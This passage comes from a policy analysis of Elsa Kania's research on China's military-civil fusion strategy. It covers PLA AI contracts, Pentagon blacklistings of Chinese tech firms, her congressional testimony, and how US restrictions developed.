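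The figures also leave out universities, which are the more likely partners for American researchers. Kania and Laskai write that several hundred Chinese universities receive military funding, teach military students or do defence research. For an American professor choosing a Chinese co-author, that number is much less reassuring than 2 per cent.

### Who wins the PLA's AI contracts

Counting contracts avoids some of these problems, because a contract shows that the PLA chose a supplier. For the CSET study *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. They used language models to help sort the notices and checked a sample by hand. The contracts went to 1,560 organisations. They looked closely at the 338 organisations that won at least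 two contracts, and divided them into state-owned enterprises, research institutions and "nontraditional vendors", meaning companies that report no state ownership.

| Repeat winners | Number | Total stated value | Average contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned enterprises | 40 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Research institutions | 55 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |
| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |

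The nontraditional vendors won 764 contracts, more than either of the other groups. Two thirds of these vendors were founded after 2010. But the state-owned companies took about 63 per cent of the money. The biggest winner among them, with 90 contracts, was CETC, the conglomerate behind the drone swarms of 2016 and 2017. The PLA seems to buy many small things from new companies and most of the expensive ones from its usual suppliers.

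This is compatible with the 2 per cent estimate, since 243 companies are a tiny part of China's technology industry. But it shows why that estimate is a poor guide to the PLA's access to commercial AI. A total of 3,789 organisations bid, and the military needs only enough competent bidders, not the participation of most companies.

The phrase "auxiliary roles" also looks dated. Sichuan Tengden, a drone maker founded in 2016, sold the PLA Rocket Force its TB-001, a medium-sized combat drone that has flown reconnaissance missions around Japan and Taiwan. McFaul and colleagues call this one of the first known cases of a company outside the state sector supplying a complete weapon system. But Tengden has ties to the state, since its founder had been a deputy director at a state aircraft design institute and two regional governments invested in it.

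The study has serious limits. It excludes classified contracts, and about a quarter of the notices give no price. The rest total only $535.5 million, while China's military spends several hundred billion dollars a year. Nontraditional vendors won 61 per cent of the contracts they bid for and state firms 63 per cent, but these similar rates are weak evidence of fair competition because each notice lists only the three most competitive bidders. The data also cannot show that MCF caused these companies to sell to the PLA. China's technology industry grew enormously in the same years, and some of them might have done so without a commission under Xi.

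The PLA appears to be looking for commercial vendors outside the traditional defence industry. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List*, a 2026 follow-up, examined the PLA's requests for proposals and found them surprisingly explicit about sensitive technology for space, cyber and psychological operations. The requests are probably this explicit because such vendors need to know what the PLA wants.

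### Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent

In 2019, Kania found no explicit sign that China's three best-known AI companies were deeply involved in military research. The main exception was Baidu's joint laboratory with CETC, which worked on AI for command and control. An Alibaba vice president had attended a conference on military big data, and Alibaba's cloud business had apparently supported data centres for military-civil fusion. Kania and Laskai thought such companies had reasons to avoid military work. It could hurt them abroad, and a company with foreign investors could not get the main defence licences.

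The Pentagon, however, put Tencent on its list of "Chinese military companies" in 2025 and added Alibaba and Baidu in June 2026 (Fortune, 2026). Alibaba sued within weeks. A company spokesperson denied that Alibaba was part of "any military-civil fusion strategy" (Global Times, *Alibaba sues US defense department over 1260H tag*, 2026).

A place on the Pentagon's list is weak evidence of military work. According to Tang (2026), in *Alibaba sues the US Defense Department*, Congress asked for the names of companies that China's military directly controls and of those that the Pentagon believes have contributed to China's defence industry. The Pentagon listed WuXi AppTec, a drug research company, partly for being "indirectly affiliated" with the PLA and a state defence agency. eWeek's *Pentagon Blacklist Hits China AI Giants Alibaba, Baidu, and Unitree* similarly describes the case against Alibaba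 and Baidu as alleged ties to state bodies. Such ties may be real and important, but they do not show that a company has a military contract or makes weapons.

The evidence about iFlytek, the speech-recognition company, is better. iFlytek Digital, a former subsidiary, won 20 contracts in the CSET data, including one for speech translation and one for a decision-support system. It was the only nontraditional vendor to win that many. iFlytek sold its shares in iFlytek Digital in 2021, but the new owners included iFlytek executives.

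None of the big three won as many public AI contracts as iFlytek Digital, so Kania's 2019 observation has held up fairly well for open procurement. It may matter less now because Alibaba publishes many of its AI models for anyone to download, and a PLA laboratory can use them without asking the company. Kania and Laskai noticed this problem with the shared AI platforms of 2021 and pointed out that the Chinese military could use open American resources in the same way.

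### From 2017 to 2023

Kania's view of MCF changed less than the titles of her publications suggest. In 2017, she thought it could give China a "structural advantage". In 2018, she and Bendett wrote that top-down management might allow deeper integration than possible in America. The 2021 brief is much more sceptical about progress, but it still says that China's system "may afford China a structural advantage" in the long term. In April 2023, she told the China commission that the United States had to recognise MCF as "a consequential component" of Beijing's plan to catch up and move ahead, especially in newer fields such as space, the deep sea and AI.

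Kania's estimate of how soon the advantage might arrive changed most. By 2021 she could see that several years of new offices and plans had done little to loosen the conglomerates' hold. The CSET contracts, which came too late to inform any of these texts, suggest that the 2021 brief was right about who gets most of the money but too doubtful about whether small private companies could win contracts.

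## Evidence of influence in Washington

Kania testified to Congress or its China commission at least four times between 2017 and 2023, so people in Washington heard her views. It is harder to show that officials used her research, and harder still to show that it changed a decision.

### Four hearings

Kania first testified in February 2017, at the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Hearing on China's Advanced Weapons*. She was then an analyst at the Long Term Strategy Group, a defence consultancy, and sat on a panel about anti-satellite, unmanned and AI weapons. In *Chinese Advances in Unmanned Systems and the Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (Kania, 2017), she told the commissioners that the PLA already had a range of drones and was starting to experiment with unmanned underwater vehicles. The commission was therefore interested in her work before *Battlefield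 Singularity*, published nine months later, made it better known.

That October, the commission drafted a recommendation that Congress require a Pentagon plan for staying ahead in advanced weapons, including autonomous systems, according to Sherman (2017) in *Panel recommends U.S. action to counter China's advanced weapons pursuit*. Kania may have helped to get autonomous systems included. But Kevin Pollpeter, who later co-wrote the CNA study of Chinese articles, was on the same panel, and the commission can only advise Congress.

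The House Intelligence Committee (2018) heard testimony from Kania the following July. The other witnesses were Michael Pillsbury of the Hudson Institute, James Phillips of the company NanoMech, and Michael Brown, who had co-written a Pentagon study of how China acquires technology. In his statement for the *Open Hearing on China’s Threat to American Government*, the chairman appeared to take the threat as given, welcoming the four experts "to help us highlight the threat posed by China". *China’s Threat to American Government and Private Sector Research and Innovation Leadership* (Kania, 2018) discussed Chinese exploitation of American research, but also raised the longer-term challenge of China's own advances, which tighter security at American laboratories would do little to stop.

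The China commission invited Kania back in June 2019 and April 2023, presumably because it had found her useful. The China Aerospace Studies Institute also reprinted the summary of her 2017 report on its website, where Air Force readers could easily find it. However, she has worked in support of the institute, and that connection may partly explain the reprint.

### A forecast she did not make

*Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, a background report by the Congressional Research Service, also cites *Battlefield Singularity* in its footnotes. The service gives members of Congress facts and options and does not recommend policy, so the citation suggests that Kania is a respected source on the PLA but is little evidence that anyone took her advice.

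Journalists gave the report a much larger audience. On the day of publication, Reuters' *Artificial intelligence dictating the pace as China races for military edge* (2017) quoted Kania's description of China as a peer competitor and her admission that much of the research was speculative. It also quoted Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company and head of a Pentagon advisory board. Schmidt had said at a recent CNAS conference that he assumed the American lead in AI would last another five years, after which the two countries would "possibly" be level.

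Two days later, TNW's *China inches toward AI supremacy as US continues to ignore science* (2017) cited Kania's CNAS report for the claim that the United States could expect to keep its lead for five more years before losing it. The report contains no such forecast. Kania wrote that the United States "may retain an edge for the time being" but seemed unlikely to keep a decisive advantage in the long term. She listed when Chinese AI would be reliable enough for war among her questions for future research. TNW's writer mentioned the Reuters story and probably mistook Schmidt's guess for a finding of the report.

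The TNW article also left out the caveat about speculation and cut her recommendations to three: limit illicit technology transfer, fund research and attract talent. It omitted her advice to look for ways to reduce the risks of an arms race. Anyone who knew the report only from this article would have thought Kania was more certain about the race, and less worried about its dangers, than she was.

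### Restrictions with other origins

In 2017 Kania supported closer screening of Chinese investment in American technology, provided it was well targeted. Congress did not need her to suggest this, since members of both parties introduced bills to toughen the rules in the month her report appeared, according to Reuters. Earlier that year, an unreleased Pentagon document had warned that Chinese firms were getting sensitive AI technology by buying stakes in American companies.

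Her advice most closely matches later policy on computer chips. Her 2017 report suggested restricting specialised AI chips, and in October 2022 the Biden administration imposed broad controls on advanced chips and the equipment for making them. But Tobin, Goldman and Kurata (2024), in *Beyond Fusion*, give a more immediate cause, the discovery that a Chinese supercomputer built to develop hypersonic missiles contained American semiconductor technology. A single sentence in a think-tank report five years earlier is unlikely to have mattered as much as that discovery.

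Tobin's account carries some weight because she was China director at the National Security Council under both Trump and Biden. She and her co-authors date senior officials' interest in MCF to 2018, when Christopher Ford, an assistant secretary of state, gave a speech about the problems it posed for export controls. A few months later, the Department of Energy refused licences for nuclear exports to a Chinese state company because it feared military use. On this account, MCF entered American policy mainly through officials who worked on proliferation and worried about technology leaving the United States. That helps to explain why the government's idea of MCF was so different from Kania's.

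### Who counts as part of fusion?

The difference began to matter in practice in May 2020, when President Trump suspended the entry of certain Chinese graduate students and researchers. His proclamation covered people who had studied at, worked for or received money from organisations that supported MCF. It defined MCF as action by or at the behest of the Chinese state to acquire foreign technology and divert it to military use.

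Kania and Laskai objected in their 2021 brief that this definition confused MCF with technology transfer, which is only part of the strategy. Emily Weinstein replied in Foreign Policy that officials had chosen the narrow definition deliberately, and that the ban affected only 3,000 to 5,000 people. Tobin and colleagues also call the affected group "very narrow", and describe its members as applicants with known military ties who were coming undercover to collect sensitive know-how.

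Weinstein answers the complaint about the definition well. A legal text can use a term in a special sense, and a definition covering all of MCF would have let the government exclude far more students. But excluding few students doesn't show that the government excluded the right ones. In her introduction to ChinaFile's *How Should the U.S. Respond to China’s Military-Civil Fusion Strategy?*, a 2021 exchange among analysts, Kania described the grounds for refusal as students' "proximity to entities engaged in MCF". A chemist could fail that test by having attended a university with a missile laboratory, even if she had never entered it. In describing undercover collectors, Tobin and colleagues assume something about each applicant that the test does not establish.

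Kania later raised another objection that would apply even to a well-drafted ban. China had created its talent programmes because so many of its best scientists went to the United States and stayed. In her view, American restrictions and hostility to immigration were helping Beijing to get them back.

### Others who wanted a narrower response

Several contributors to the ChinaFile exchange agreed with Kania that the Trump administration had used the term "military-civil fusion" (MCF) too freely. One advised officials to invoke MCF only in "the most discrete and targeted way" and cited the TikTok ban as a cautionary example. The Department of Commerce had since removed its announcement linking the company to MCF, and the contributor said the real grounds for the ban were data collection and privacy. The contributor still thought that tracing links between the PLA and supposedly private firms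 could help officials make policy.

Other contributors wanted to talk less about China's methods. One favoured narrow controls on the most important technologies but put more emphasis on faster Pentagon purchasing and welcoming foreign researchers. Another doubted that anyone yet understood MCF well enough to say what it was, and wanted better measures of civil-military integration in both countries. This is a fair challenge to Kania as well as to the officials she criticised, because her own evidence was largely plans, funds and licences.

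The last comment repeats the fourth myth from the CNAS brief almost word for word, so it does not count as independent support. But it also contains the most specific proposal in the exchange, which is that Washington should require Chinese companies to disclose their military work and give those that avoid it better access to the American market. This might divide Beijing from the companies it depends on. The proposal depends on whether companies can refuse to work with the PLA and whether Americans can check their disclosures, and both are doubtful.

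Anja Manuel and Kathleen Hicks had urged restraint before Kania did. In July 2020, six months before the brief, they published *Can China's Military Win the Tech War?* in Foreign Affairs. They wanted the United States to take MCF seriously without overreacting, and they expected China's bureaucratic approach to waste time and money. Hicks became deputy secretary of defense under Biden, so the new administration had a senior official who already held much the same view as Kania. It would therefore be a mistake to credit the CNAS brief with any restraint that followed.

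### Targeted language, broad tools

Biden's officials talked about MCF less than Trump's had. They described their approach to protecting technology as "narrow and targeted", or as a small yard with a high fence, meaning strict controls on a few things. This was close to what Kania wanted. But Tobin and colleagues report that as of August 2024 the administration had kept the earlier measures, including the visa restrictions.

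Congress, meanwhile, had written a broad idea of fusion into law. An act passed at the start of 2021 requires the Pentagon to list Chinese military companies that operate in the United States, including those that qualify as a "military-civil fusion contributor". A research partnership with China's industry ministry or an address in an MCF enterprise zone can count towards this, but both are poor signs of military work. Kania told the China commission in 2023 that once the Party declares fusion a priority, people across the system tend to put the label on their projects even when it hardly fits.

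The courts have given the Pentagon considerable discretion over which firms it lists as Chinese military companies. In September 2025, a federal judge upheld the listing of the drone maker DJI. He rejected the claim that the Communist Party indirectly owned the company, but accepted that DJI had received state support and that its drones had substantial military uses. This case is stronger than one based only on a company's address in a military-civil fusion zone. Both sides in Ukraine have used Chinese commercial drones, and Kania's 2023 testimony mentions a report that the PLA trained for urban warfare with a small DJI ground robot. Still, many useful products have military uses, so a test based on such uses will include companies that never set out to supply an army. The list now includes Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu, and has moved away from the kind of targeting that Kania recommended.

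Tobin and colleagues think narrow measures cannot work against a country that has deliberately erased the boundary between civilian and military technology. They also criticise China specialists for being reluctant to judge whether military-civil fusion has succeeded, and argue that it has. Their main examples are BeiDou, China's satellite navigation system, and shipbuilding, where China went from 5 per cent of the world's merchant tonnage in 1999 to first place in 2023. China's third aircraft carrier shares assembly facilities with commercial ships, including some for foreign customers.

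These are serious military advantages, but both began long before Xi made fusion a national strategy. BeiDou emerged as a military system in the 2000s, and much of the growth in shipbuilding could have come from ordinary industrial policy. Tobin and colleagues' case that China's civilian industry strengthens its military is much stronger than their case that MCF is responsible. The cause matters a great deal to anyone deciding whether a company's link to MCF is a good reason to restrict it, though it may not matter to an American admiral.

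### Kania in 2023

Kania was more worried in her April 2023 testimony than in the 2021 brief. She told the commission that the scope and scale of MCF were "probably on track to exceed comparable American initiatives". The PLA's copy of the Pentagon's commercial technology unit had spread from Shenzhen to Dalian, Chongqing and Shaanxi, and the Chinese government had cut the number of certificates a company needed for defence work from four to three. She still reported waste and probable corruption, and still thought forced technology transfers were feasible but unlikely to work on a large scale.

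She repeated the 2 per cent estimate but now added that a few important suppliers could matter more than the total. This concession matters because the brief had used the low percentage to calm fears about Chinese companies in general.

Most of her recommendations concerned American strengths, such as research funding, skilled immigration and faster military purchasing. She also called for a targeted approach to protecting technology. She said little about how to choose the targets beyond the need to limit damage to American research and business, so officials who agreed with her would still have had to decide which companies and technologies to restrict.

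That summer, in the podcast interview *The myths and realities of China’s Military-Civil Fusion program*, Kaiser Kuo asked Kania about the change of tone. She replied that her thinking had not changed much. She said the brief was meant to correct a public debate that had reached "a fever pitch", while the testimony dealt with what China had done since. In her view, MCF could be both overhyped and highly concerning, because even small successes in a few technologies could have large effects. Her explanation is plausible, though the sentence about overtaking American initiatives is hard to imagine in the 2021 brief.

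Kania also gave an example of how fusion could harm Beijing. She connected the Chinese balloon that crossed the United States in early 2023, causing a diplomatic crisis, with Eagles Men, a company whose founding scientist had developed high-altitude airships and was eager to work with the PLA. She suggested that MCF encouraged such people to sell their ideas to the military, and that the central government did not always know what they were doing.

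Kania was modest about her influence, telling Kuo she hoped the brief had been "of some utility" in refining the debate. She saw some effort under Biden to make restrictions more targeted, but thought Washington had "to some extent" missed its chance to use market access to keep China's global companies away from military work.
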